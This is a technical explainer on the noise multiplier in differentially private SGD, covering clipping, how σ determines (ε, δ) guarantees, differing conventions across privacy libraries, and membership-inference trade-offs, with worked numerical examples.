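# The noise multiplier in DP-SGD: how it sets epsilon and how it affects training

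## Stochastic gradient descent with differential privacy

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a machine-learning model so that the result depends only slightly on any single record in the training data. It modifies ordinary gradient-based training by limiting the size of each record's gradient and then adding random noise to the combined gradient of each batch. The noise multiplier, written σ, sets the amount of noise. More noise protects individual records better but makes each training step less accurate.

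Differentially private training has now been used for fairly large models. In *VaultGemma*, the VaultGemma Team (2025) released a one-billion-parameter language model trained entirely with differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's privacy level as ε = 2.

### Training loss and population loss

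Suppose a hospital has n past admission records and wants a model that predicts from a record whether the patient will be readmitted within a month. Learning theory treats the n records as independent draws from an underlying distribution, which gives the probability of each kind of record among the patients the hospital serves, including future ones. The hospital sees only the sample, but it wants the model to be accurate over the whole distribution.

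The model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; x) measures how badly the model does on record x. Averaging it over the sample gives the training loss, and averaging it over the whole distribution gives the population loss:

L_train(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ)

L_pop(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x)], where x is a fresh draw from the distribution

The training loss can be computed from the training set, but the population loss can't. A model that memorises its training records can push the training loss close to zero and still do badly on new records. A claim about how fast a model "converges to the underlying distribution" is about population loss, while many of the relevant theorems are about training loss. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) prove their main bounds for training loss and derive bounds for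 unseen data separately. They note that the derived bounds are known to be tight only for some settings.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the training loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss is a list of d slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A small step against the gradient therefore reduces the loss. Computing the gradient over all n records at every step is expensive, so SGD picks a random batch of B records and uses their average:

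θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ)

Here η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The batch average is correct in expectation, but each draw has a random error that tends to shrink as the batch grows. Ordinary training is therefore noisy even without the noise added for privacy.

### Neighbouring datasets and the (ε, δ) guarantee

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same procedure on two nearly identical datasets, called neighbours. In the usual convention for DP-SGD, neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a single record. Some authors, including Bassily and colleagues, instead define neighbours as datasets that differ by swapping one record for another. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a survey of the field, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) count a guarantee under the swapping convention as roughly twice as strong at the same ε, so two values of ε can be compared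 only if they use the same convention.

Whoever trains the model also chooses what counts as a record. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia articles, they treated each sequence of 512 tokens (word fragments) as a record. A long article fills several sequences, so the guarantee for the whole article is weaker than the guarantee for each sequence.

Let M be a randomised training procedure. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

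Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, S could be "all models that give this patient a readmission risk above 90%". If we ignore δ, the inequality caps how much more likely one record can make any outcome. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, so the model has learned nothing from the data. The cap is a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

Epsilon limits how confident an attacker who knows every other record can become that a particular person's record is in the dataset. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives that an attacker who starts from even odds can reach a belief of at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) after seeing the model, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. An attacker who starts with a suspicion of only 1% can reach about 2.7% at ε = 1, but 97% at ε = 8. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, the privacy researcher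 who blogs as Ted calculates that a 10% suspicion can become 94% at ε = 5, and calls the trend scary.

On this reading, ε = 8 offers almost no protection, and *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) accepts this for an attacker who has already narrowed the possibilities to two. The paper also considers an attacker who knows less, such as one who knows a person's year of birth but has 365 candidate birthdays. At ε = 8, the attacker can no longer guess reliably once there are about 18 equally likely candidates. This protection is real, but it depends on the noise being Gaussian, because the differential privacy inequality alone would still permit a procedure that reveals the correct one of 18 candidates more than 99% of the time at ε = 8.

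Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one. They describe ε ≤ 10 as a widely used but previously unwritten goal, so it is better read as a summary of practice than as a result.

δ is a small allowance by which the ε bound may fail. It is often described as "the probability that something goes wrong", which Ted calls a shortcut that is sometimes inaccurate. The description is right in the worst case, since a procedure could satisfy the definition while exposing each record outright with probability δ. Such a procedure would expose δn of n records on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n. Gaussian noise does not fail in this way, because when it breaks the bound for one ε, a looser bound with a larger ε still holds.

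An ε is meaningless without its δ, because a given amount of Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a formula for these pairs. When the noise's standard deviation equals the most that one record can shift the output, the formula gives ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε ≈ 3.1 at δ = 10⁻³. The protection is the same in both cases. As Terada and colleagues point out, whoever reports a guarantee can choose δ to make ε look smaller, and a reader who looks only at ε may mistake the difference for better privacy.

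The remedy is to fix δ first. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) follows a typical protocol, which holds δ, the number of training steps and the sampling rate constant, then varies σ and records the resulting ε. Its default δ is 1/n, at the high end of the range that the worst-case argument recommends.

### The algorithm

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version of DP-SGD in general use. Before training, the trainer fixes a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, an expected batch size B, a learning rate η and a number of steps T. The sampling rate is q = B/n, where n is the number of training examples.

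1. Draw a batch by Poisson subsampling: go through all n records and include each one with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
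5. To each of the d coordinates of the sum, add an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation σC.
6. Divide the result by B.
7. Multiply by η and subtract from the parameters.

In one line, with z standing for a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers:

θ_new = θ − (η/B) · ( Σ clip(∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ)) + σC·z )

After the last step, a procedure called a privacy accountant computes ε from σ, q, T and δ. Practitioners often choose ε first and solve for the σ that achieves it, as *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) does.

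DP-SGD clips gradients because a neural network puts no limit on their size, and one unusual record could produce a gradient so large that a fixed amount of noise would not hide it. After clipping, adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping threshold C, so noise proportional to C is enough. Each record's gradient must be clipped separately. Clipping the batch average, which is usually enough when the purpose isn't privacy, would not limit a single record's influence within the batch.

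Clipping biases the gradient before any noise is added. It shrinks large gradients and leaves small ones unchanged, so the average of the clipped gradients no longer points in the direction of the true gradient, even in expectation. *Beyond Data Splitting* (2026) notes that convergence proofs that assume an unbiased gradient therefore do not apply to DP-SGD.

Under Poisson subsampling, the batch size is random and can be zero. *Beyond Data Splitting* therefore divides by a number B fixed before training, instead of by the actual batch size, so the update is well defined on every draw. When the batch is empty, the step consists of noise alone.

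Most training code shuffles the data instead of using Poisson subsampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) compares the two procedures. Random shuffling permutes the dataset and cuts it into consecutive batches, so each record is due once per pass. With Poisson subsampling, a record has roughly a 37% chance of missing every batch in 1/q steps, and it may also appear in several. Abadi and colleagues shuffled in practice but assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis", and this mismatch affects how far one can trust a reported ε.

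DP-SGD adds noise at every training step. Abadi and colleagues considered adding it only to the finished model, but nobody has a tight description of how a neural network's final parameters depend on one training record, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. One record's effect on a single gradient sum is much easier to bound. Adding noise at every step also protects against an attacker who can read the model's parameters, knows exactly how the training worked, and perhaps controls all the other records.

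### One update by hand

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently θ = (2, 1), and that C = 2, σ = 1, η = 0.5 and B = 4. The Poisson draw includes three records.

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 8) | 10 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 2) |
| Sum | (6.6, 11.2) | | (1.8, 2.8) |

The noise has standard deviation σC = 2 in each coordinate. If the two draws are −2.6 and 0.4, the noisy sum is (−0.8, 3.2). Dividing by 4 gives (−0.2, 0.8), and the update moves the parameters to (2.1, 0.6).

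Without noise, the same clipped gradients would have led to (1.775, 0.65). With noise, the second parameter ends up close to that value, but the first moves in the wrong direction because an ordinary draw of noise was larger than the signal in that coordinate.

Removing record 1 changes the clipped sum to (0.6, 1.2), a shift of length exactly 2. The unclipped sum would have shifted by 10. Suppose an attacker sees the noisy sum (−0.8, 3.2), knows that records 2 and 3 were in the batch, and wants to know whether record 1 was too. Under the Gaussian density, this sum is about 1.13 times as likely without record 1 as with it. This evidence is weak and favors the wrong conclusion, since record 1 was in the batch. Other noise draws would reveal more, and the (ε, δ) guarantee has to cover those too, over all T steps.

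### Where the method came from, and the claim about speed

Noisy gradient methods predate their use in deep learning. Bassily and colleagues credit Williams and McSherry with the first study of gradient descent with noisy updates, and list several stochastic versions that followed. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate presented one of these in *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates* (2013). They worked on linear classification, where the loss keeps gradients bounded, so they did not need clipping.

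Bassily and colleagues used the randomness of sampling to run far more steps with little extra privacy loss. Their algorithm picks one random record per step and takes n² steps on a dataset of n records. Their theory assumes convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, so it does not cover neural networks. Abadi and colleagues later introduced per-record clipping and a tighter way of adding up the privacy loss, which together let them train neural networks at single-digit ε.

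Researchers commonly describe DP-SGD as trading speed for privacy, since more noise lowers ε but slows the model's fit to the data. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2025) proves that DP-SGD converges under standard assumptions, whatever the noise variance. It adds that more noise will "naturally slow down the convergence rate in practice", but does not prove this and leaves convergence rates to future work. *Coupling public and private gradient provably helps optimization* (2023) gives a bound on the gradient norm that shrinks more slowly when σ is larger. It also notes that the privacy guarantee depends on σ, batch size and the number of steps, so changing σ alone affects both the guarantee and the training.

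The first half of the claim holds as long as δ, q and T stay fixed. The second half is ambiguous. A "slower" fit could mean that training needs more updates to reach the same loss, that the loss stops falling at a higher level however long training runs, or that the model needs more records to get equally close to the underlying distribution. More updates could solve the first problem, but they raise ε if σ stays the same, and they don't solve the other two.

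## What the noise multiplier measures

The noise multiplier σ is the ratio of the noise to the largest change that one record can cause. Let s be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each coordinate of the summed gradient. Let Δ be the sensitivity of the sum, meaning the greatest distance it can move between two neighbouring datasets. Then

σ = s / Δ

When neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record, clipping makes Δ equal to the clipping norm C, so σ = s / C. Google's dp_accounting library, which computes privacy guarantees, uses this definition.

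Both s and C have the units of a gradient (loss per unit of parameter), so their ratio σ has no units. At σ = 4, the standard deviation of the noise in any direction is four times the most that one record can add to the sum. The definition doesn't include the other records in the batch, so σ alone doesn't show how large the noise is relative to the whole batch's gradient.

### From the summed gradient to the weights

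Four quantities derived from σ are easy to confuse with it. The values below are for C = 4, σ = 4, B = 600 and η = 0.05, close to a set-up that Abadi and colleagues used to recognise handwritten digits.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier | σ | 4 |
| Noise on the summed gradient | σC | 16 |
| Noise on the averaged gradient | σC/B | 0.027 |
| Noise-batch ratio | σ/B | 0.0067 |
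| Noise reaching each weight in one step | ησC/B | 0.0013 |

After the noise is added to the sum, dividing by B and multiplying by η doesn't change the guarantee, because an attacker who knows B and η could undo both. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky et al., 2026) notes that momentum and other processing of the noisy gradient don't affect privacy either. A smaller learning rate therefore adds less noise to the weights at the same ε, but it shrinks the useful part of the step by the same factor. The last row of the table holds only for plain SGD, because optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate separately and so change the noise in a more complicated way.

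### Why the clipping norm does not affect ε

Dividing the noisy sum by C gives

(1/C) · ( Σ clip(∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ)) + σC·z ) = Σ clip(∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ))/C + σ·z

On the right, each record contributes a vector of length at most 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ, whatever the value of C. Anyone who knows C can convert one version into the other, so both reveal the same information.

For this reason, privacy accountants don't take C as an input. An example in the *jax_privacy.accounting* module of Google's JAX Privacy library uses σ = 3, 512 steps, q = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, which gives ε = 3.77 whether C is 0.1 or 10. This ε is a worst-case bound that assumes some record's gradient norm reaches C. If every gradient is much shorter than C, less information leaks, but the computed ε doesn't change.

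Training does depend on C. The three gradients in the hand-worked update had lengths 10, 1 and 4. Keeping σ = 1 and changing only C gives these results:

| C | Length of clipped sum | Noise per coordinate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 7.07 | 4 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 13 | 10 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 13 | 20 | 0.65 |

When C is 1 or less, clipping scales every gradient down to length C. Halving C then halves both the signal and the noise, and doubling the learning rate would undo the change. Above C = 10, clipping has no effect, so raising C only adds noise. Clipping at a small C also changes the direction of the summed gradient, by about 20 degrees at C = 1.

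Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Here the median is 4, which happens to give the best ratio in the table. But the median depends on private data. JAX Privacy's *Source code for jax_privacy.clipping* can return the length of each record's gradient, but its sensitivity guarantee doesn't cover those lengths, and it includes a warning to handle them with care.

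### The same σ in a larger batch

DP-SGD adds noise once per update, regardless of how many gradients are in the sum. If the batch grows from 600 to 6,000 records, the noise on the sum keeps a standard deviation of σC, while the noise on the average falls to a tenth of its previous level. The average gradient keeps about the same norm if the new records resemble the old ones, so the same σ distorts the update less.

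*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training by the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, where B is the batch size. It treats σ as governing privacy and σ/B as the better predictor of how well the model learns. For example, a ratio of 2⁻¹⁰ corresponds to σ = 1 at a batch size of 1,024 and to σ = 64 at a batch size of 65,536.

The noise-batch ratio leaves out the error from drawing a random batch. McKenna and colleagues justify this by arguing that the privacy noise is usually larger. The approximation gets worse as the batch size B grows, because at a fixed σ the variance of the privacy noise falls as 1/B², while the sampling variance falls only as 1/B.

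The getting-started guide for TensorFlow Privacy describes a tuning method based on the same ratio. The trainer starts with B = 1, finds the largest σ (usually 0.01 or less) that still gives an acceptable model, and then multiplies σ and B by the same constant. Raising σ from 0.01 to 1 and B from 1 to 100 leaves the noise in the average gradient unchanged but gives far more privacy.

For a dataset of fixed size, a larger batch also means a higher sampling rate, which raises ε unless σ goes up or training takes fewer steps. It is therefore hard to interpret a value of σ without knowing the batch size, the dataset size and the number of steps. The *FAQ* for Opacus, a library that adds differential privacy to PyTorch, gives 0.1 to 2 as the typical range for σ, but bringing ε down to 1 in the JAX Privacy example above takes σ = 9.66.

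### Why published values are hard to compare

Opacus, TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy use the same noise multiplier in ordinary DP-SGD, but their documentation describes it differently. Opacus' *Privacy Engine* defines it as the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the sensitivity, while TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.DPKerasSGDOptimizer* defines it as the ratio of the standard deviation to the clipping norm. These definitions are equivalent when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. By default, Opacus adds the noise to the sum of the gradients before averaging, as in the standard algorithm.

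In TensorFlow Privacy, B is the number of microbatches, the groups of records that the library clips together. By default, each microbatch holds one record. With ten records per microbatch, a batch of 600 has B = 60, and the noise on the average is ten times larger than with the default. Removing one record can also reverse the direction of its microbatch's clipped gradient, which changes the sum by up to 2C instead of C.

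JAX Privacy's *JAX & Flax API* describes the multiplier as the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient. It adds that the code first multiplies the multiplier by C/B, so the noise on the average is σC/B, as in the other libraries. A reader who missed this scaling would overestimate the noise by a factor of 150 at C = 4 and B = 600.

JAX Privacy's lower-level noise function takes the absolute standard deviation instead of the multiplier (*Source code for jax_privacy.noise_addition*). Someone who wants σ = 4 at C = 4 must enter 16, and entering 4 gives σ = 1. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues warn in *JAX-Privacy* (2026) that a mistake like this is hard to notice because a model with too little noise trains smoothly and reaches better accuracy. To help prevent it, the library's clipping function provides its sensitivity, which is C for a sum and C/B if the function has divided the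 sum by B.

Research papers also state the noise in different ways. Gaponov and colleagues use σ_DP for the noise on the average gradient, in units of C. This is the noise-batch ratio, so σ_DP = 0.0067 at a batch size of 600 is the same as σ = 4. In their paper, σ without a subscript measures how much gradients vary between records, not privacy noise.

The definition of neighbours can change σ by a factor of two. Replacing a record takes one clipped gradient out of the sum and puts another in. If both have length C and point in opposite directions, the sum moves by 2C. Noise of standard deviation 16 at C = 4 is then four times the clipping norm but twice the sensitivity, and an author could report either 4 or 2 as the multiplier. Gaponov and colleagues divide the standard deviation by C even when neighbours differ by replacement, and account for the factor of two when they calculate ε.

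An (ε, δ) guarantee for adding or removing a record implies a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacing one. For example, (2, 10⁻⁵) becomes (4, 8.4 × 10⁻⁵). A guarantee for replacing a record doesn't imply one for adding or removing a record.

Some implementations clip each layer's gradient separately. The sensitivity of the whole gradient is then the square root of the sum of the squared thresholds, and Opacus multiplies σ by this sensitivity to get the standard deviation of the noise. Two layers clipped at 4 have a joint sensitivity of about 5.7, so noise of standard deviation 16 gives σ ≈ 2.8, whereas dividing by a single layer's threshold would give σ = 4.

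A user in the PyTorch forum thread *What is the Privacy Accounting usage?* asks why Opacus example code divides the clipping norm C by the square root of the number of layers. The division makes the per-layer thresholds combine to exactly C. Abadi and colleagues instead clip each layer at 4 and have the accountant add up the privacy cost of all the layers, so their σ = 4 describes the noise on one layer.

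### When the noise is longer than the gradient

The digit-recognition network of Abadi and colleagues is small, but the noise vector across all its weights is still longer than the clipped gradient can be. The network takes 60 numbers per image, passes them through 1,000 hidden units and outputs a score for each of the ten digits. Counting biases, it has 60 × 1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 × 10 + 10 = 71,010 weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses σ = 4 and B = 600 and clips the whole gradient at C = 4 instead of layer by layer.

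The noise on the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 4 × 4 / 600 ≈ 0.027 in each coordinate. Over all 71,010 coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about √71,010 × 0.027 ≈ 7.1. With this many dimensions, the length typically varies by only about 0.02 from one draw to the next.

The average of 600 clipped gradients can't be longer than 4, and it reaches 4 only if every gradient is at least that long and they all point the same way. The noise is therefore at least 1.8 times as long as the average. In general, the noise is σ√d/B times as long as the longest possible average, a ratio that doesn't depend on C.

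The network learns even though the noise is longer than the average clipped gradient. With σ = 4 and each layer clipped separately, Abadi and colleagues reached 95% test accuracy at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 98.3% without privacy. Clipping each layer separately raises the maximum length of the average gradient to about 5.7, which is still shorter than the noise.

The comparison of lengths is misleading because the noise spreads over 71,010 directions, while the average gradient points in only one. Nearly all of the noise is therefore perpendicular to the gradient. Along the gradient's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.027. Even an average gradient of length 0.4 is about 15 times that, so the step almost always makes progress in the direction of the clipped gradient.

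These sideways pushes also partly cancel over time, because DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step. Suppose the average clipped gradient keeps a length of 1 and the same direction. After k steps the signals add up to a length of k, while the noise adds up to only about 7.1 × √k:

| Steps | Accumulated signal | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 | 400 | 142 |

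The training set has 60,000 images, so 50 steps are about half a pass through the data.

In real training the gradient changes direction as the weights move, so the signal doesn't build up this steadily. The gradient also shrinks as the model approaches a minimum, while the noise stays the same size. The sideways movement also raises the loss, by an amount that depends on how sharply the loss curves in those directions.

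Adding hidden units increases d and gives the noise vector a larger norm, yet Abadi and colleagues found that it did not reduce accuracy. They call this result somewhat counterintuitive and suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better, but they leave the explanation to further analysis.

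## The epsilon of a single noisy step

Only the noise along a record's own gradient hides that record, so computing ε for one step is a one-dimensional problem, however many parameters the model has. Noise perpendicular to the batch gradient does little to stop a training step from making progress.

Suppose the step uses every record in the dataset and training stops after it, so that σ alone determines the guarantee. Real DP-SGD samples records and takes many steps, both of which change ε. The Gaussian mechanism is a procedure that computes a quantity and adds Gaussian noise to it once.

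### Reducing the gradient to one number

An attacker sees the noisy sum, knows every record but one, and wants to know whether the last one is in the dataset. The attacker can subtract the clipped gradients of the known records, which leaves only noise if the last record is absent, or noise plus that record's clipped gradient g if it is present.

The noise has the same spread in every direction, so its part perpendicular to g looks the same in both cases and the attacker can ignore it. That leaves the part along g. In the worst case g has length C, and dividing by C gives a single number y:

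record absent: y ~ N(0, σ²)

record present: y ~ N(1, σ²)

Here N(m, v) is the Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v.

The update worked by hand earlier, with C = 2 and σ = 1, fits this setting if its three records are the whole dataset. Subtracting the clipped gradients of records 2 and 3 from the noisy sum (−0.8, 3.2) leaves (−1.4, 2). Its component along record 1's gradient is 0.76, and dividing by C gives y = 0.38. This is slightly closer to 0 than to 1, which is why the evidence favored record 1 being absent, although it was present.

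A record with a shorter gradient gets more protection. If the gradient's length is C/4, the record moves y by only 0.25, and at σ = 1 it is as hard to detect as a worst-case record at σ = 4. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, prove that a larger shift always weakens the guarantee, so it is enough to calculate epsilon for the largest shift, 1.

### The privacy loss

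The privacy loss L measures how strongly an outcome points to the record's presence. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's probability density with the record and its density without it. For two Gaussians with the same variance, most of the terms cancel:

L(y) = [y² − (y − 1)²] / (2σ²) = (y − ½) / σ²

At y = 0.38 and σ = 1, the loss is −0.12. This outcome is therefore e^0.12 ≈ 1.13 times as likely without record 1, which matches the earlier calculation.

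Because y is random, so is L. When the record is present, y has mean 1 and variance σ². L is y shifted by ½ and divided by σ², so

L ~ N( 1/(2σ²), 1/σ² )

When the record is absent, the mean is −1/(2σ²) and the variance is the same.

At σ = 1, the privacy loss L has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. At σ = 4, the mean is about 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so an attacker's success depends mostly on a lucky draw of the noise. L has no upper limit because y can be arbitrarily large, so Gaussian noise does not satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 for any finite ε.

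### The exact relation between σ, ε and δ

One could choose ε so that L exceeds it with probability at most δ. That would be enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but it is stricter than the definition, which requires

Pr[S | present] − e^ε · Pr[S | absent] ≤ δ

for every set S of outcomes. The left side is largest when S contains exactly the outcomes with L > ε. Each of those adds a positive amount, and any other outcome would add nothing or subtract something. By the formula for L, these are the outcomes with y > ½ + εσ². Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, the two probabilities are

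Pr[L > ε | present] = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ)

Pr[L > ε | absent] = Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ)

and the smallest δ that works is

δ = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ)

Balle and Wang call noise calibrated this way the analytic Gaussian mechanism. The formula can't be rearranged to give ε or σ directly, but a computer can find either with a simple search because δ falls steadily as ε or σ rises.

For example, at σ = 1 and ε = 4, the set S contains the outcomes with y > 4.5. Their probability is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ with the record and 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ without it. Multiplying the second probability by e⁴ ≈ 55 and subtracting the result from the first gives δ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

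In this example, the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability about 5δ. Some researchers prefer a stricter condition, probabilistic differential privacy, which requires the loss to stay between −ε and ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) calibrates Gaussian noise to this condition. For the same noise, σ = 1, and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 4.8, compared with 4.4 under the usual definition.

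### The classical rule

Before this formula, the standard way to choose the noise was the rule

σ ≥ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For a single step, Abadi and colleagues give ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/σ, which holds when ε < 1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 4.84/σ.

| σ | Exact ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε from the classical rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 9.69 |
| 1 | 4.38 | 4.84 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
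| 8 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) lists these exact values, rounded, for every row except σ = 8.

The proof of the classical rule covers only ε up to 1, which here means only the last row. The rule is safe there but adds more noise than necessary, requiring σ = 4.84 to reach ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ when 3.73 is enough. The excess arises because the proof uses the stricter condition on L and replaces the Gaussian tail probability with an approximate bound. As ε approaches zero, the σ required by the rule grows to infinity, while the exact formula gives ε = 0 at δ = 10⁻⁵ with σ of about 40,000, which is still far too much noise for training.

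At σ = 0.5 the error is more serious, because the rule gives a smaller ε than the step's true ε. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that at δ = 10⁻⁵ the rule happens to hold up to ε = 8.43 and fails beyond that.

No rule that sets σ to a constant divided by ε can work for every ε. Under such a rule, halving the noise doubles ε but quadruples the average privacy loss, 1/(2σ²). At small enough σ, the average loss is greater than the rule's ε, so the privacy loss exceeds ε more than half the time. Balle and Wang show that for large ε and any practical δ, σ must be at least 1/√(2ε).

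Zhao and colleagues list twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that made this mistake, using the classical rule, or a slightly older version of it, where it doesn't hold. Most of the shortfalls are modest. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for instance, Ermis and Cemgil added noise of 0.4845 times the sensitivity when they needed 0.4999. Heikkilä and colleagues targeted ε = 31.62 at δ = 10⁻⁴, further outside the valid range. For their noise level of 0.1374, the exact formula gives an ε of about 53. The classical Gaussian mechanism in diffprivlib, a Python library for differential privacy, now guards against the error by accepting only values of ε up to 1.

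The exact formula gives the least Gaussian noise that achieves a given guarantee. When ε is large, a different noise distribution can achieve the same guarantee with less noise. The mechanisms in *mind the gap* (2026) mix a Gaussian centred on zero with others whose centres depend on the sensitivity, and they need substantially less noise than the analytic Gaussian mechanism.

### How often an attacker can detect the record

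At σ = 1 the exact ε is 4.38, so apart from the allowance δ, one record can make an outcome up to 80 times as likely. Ratios that large are rare, since a ratio above 80 requires y > 4.88, which happens about once in 19,000 runs even when the record is present. An attacker's success rate over many runs is a more informative measure of the protection.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, treat the attack as a statistical test. The attacker can report the record as present when it is absent (a false positive) or miss it when it is present (a false negative). A trade-off curve gives the lowest false-negative rate that any test can achieve at each false-positive rate α.

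For a single noisy step the best test reports the record as present whenever y exceeds a threshold, because L rises with y. A false-positive rate of α puts the threshold at σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When the record is present, y falls below this threshold with probability

β = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 1/σ )

Dong and colleagues define a procedure as μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling from its output whether a record was included is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with one draw. Dividing y by σ shows that one noisy step meets this definition with μ = 1/σ, the smallest μ for which it does.

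At σ = 1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the attacker reports the record as present when y > Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645. When the record is present, the attacker detects it about 26% of the time.

| σ | μ | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 64% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 26% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8% | 0.23% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 6% | 0.15% |

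An attacker guessing at random with a false positive rate of 5% or 0.1% would detect the record at that same rate. At σ = 4 the attacker does only slightly better. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 (σ = 2) as reasonably private, μ = 1 (σ = 1) as borderline and μ = 3 (σ ≈ 0.33) as basically non-private. These labels are judgements about exact error rates. At μ = 3, an attacker can keep both its false positive and false negative rates down to 7%.

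The attacker's relative advantage is larger at low false-positive rates. At σ = 1, the detection rate is about 5 times the false-positive rate in the 5% column and 18 times in the 0.1% column. Kulynych and Honkela give a ratio of 55 at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. A large ε therefore best describes an attacker who accuses very few people, and only on the strongest evidence.

A trainer can also start from the error rates and solve for the noise, as *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) proposes. Rearranging the formula for β gives

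σ = 1 / ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β) )

To keep detection at or below 10% at a 5% false-positive rate (α = 0.05, β = 0.9), the trainer needs σ ≈ 2.75. This gives ε ≈ 1.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### One σ gives many values of ε

The exact formula gives the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs that one noisy step satisfies. At σ = 1 the curve includes these:

| ε | Smallest δ at σ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.021 |
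| 3 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

The δ in the top row is the largest possible gap between an attacker's detection rate and false-positive rate, here 38 percentage points.

When two guarantees use different values of δ, the one with the larger ε can be more private. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) compares ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For Gaussian noise, the first has μ = 1.26 and the second μ = 1.31, so the first is more private. For a single step, these values correspond to σ ≈ 0.79 and σ ≈ 0.76.

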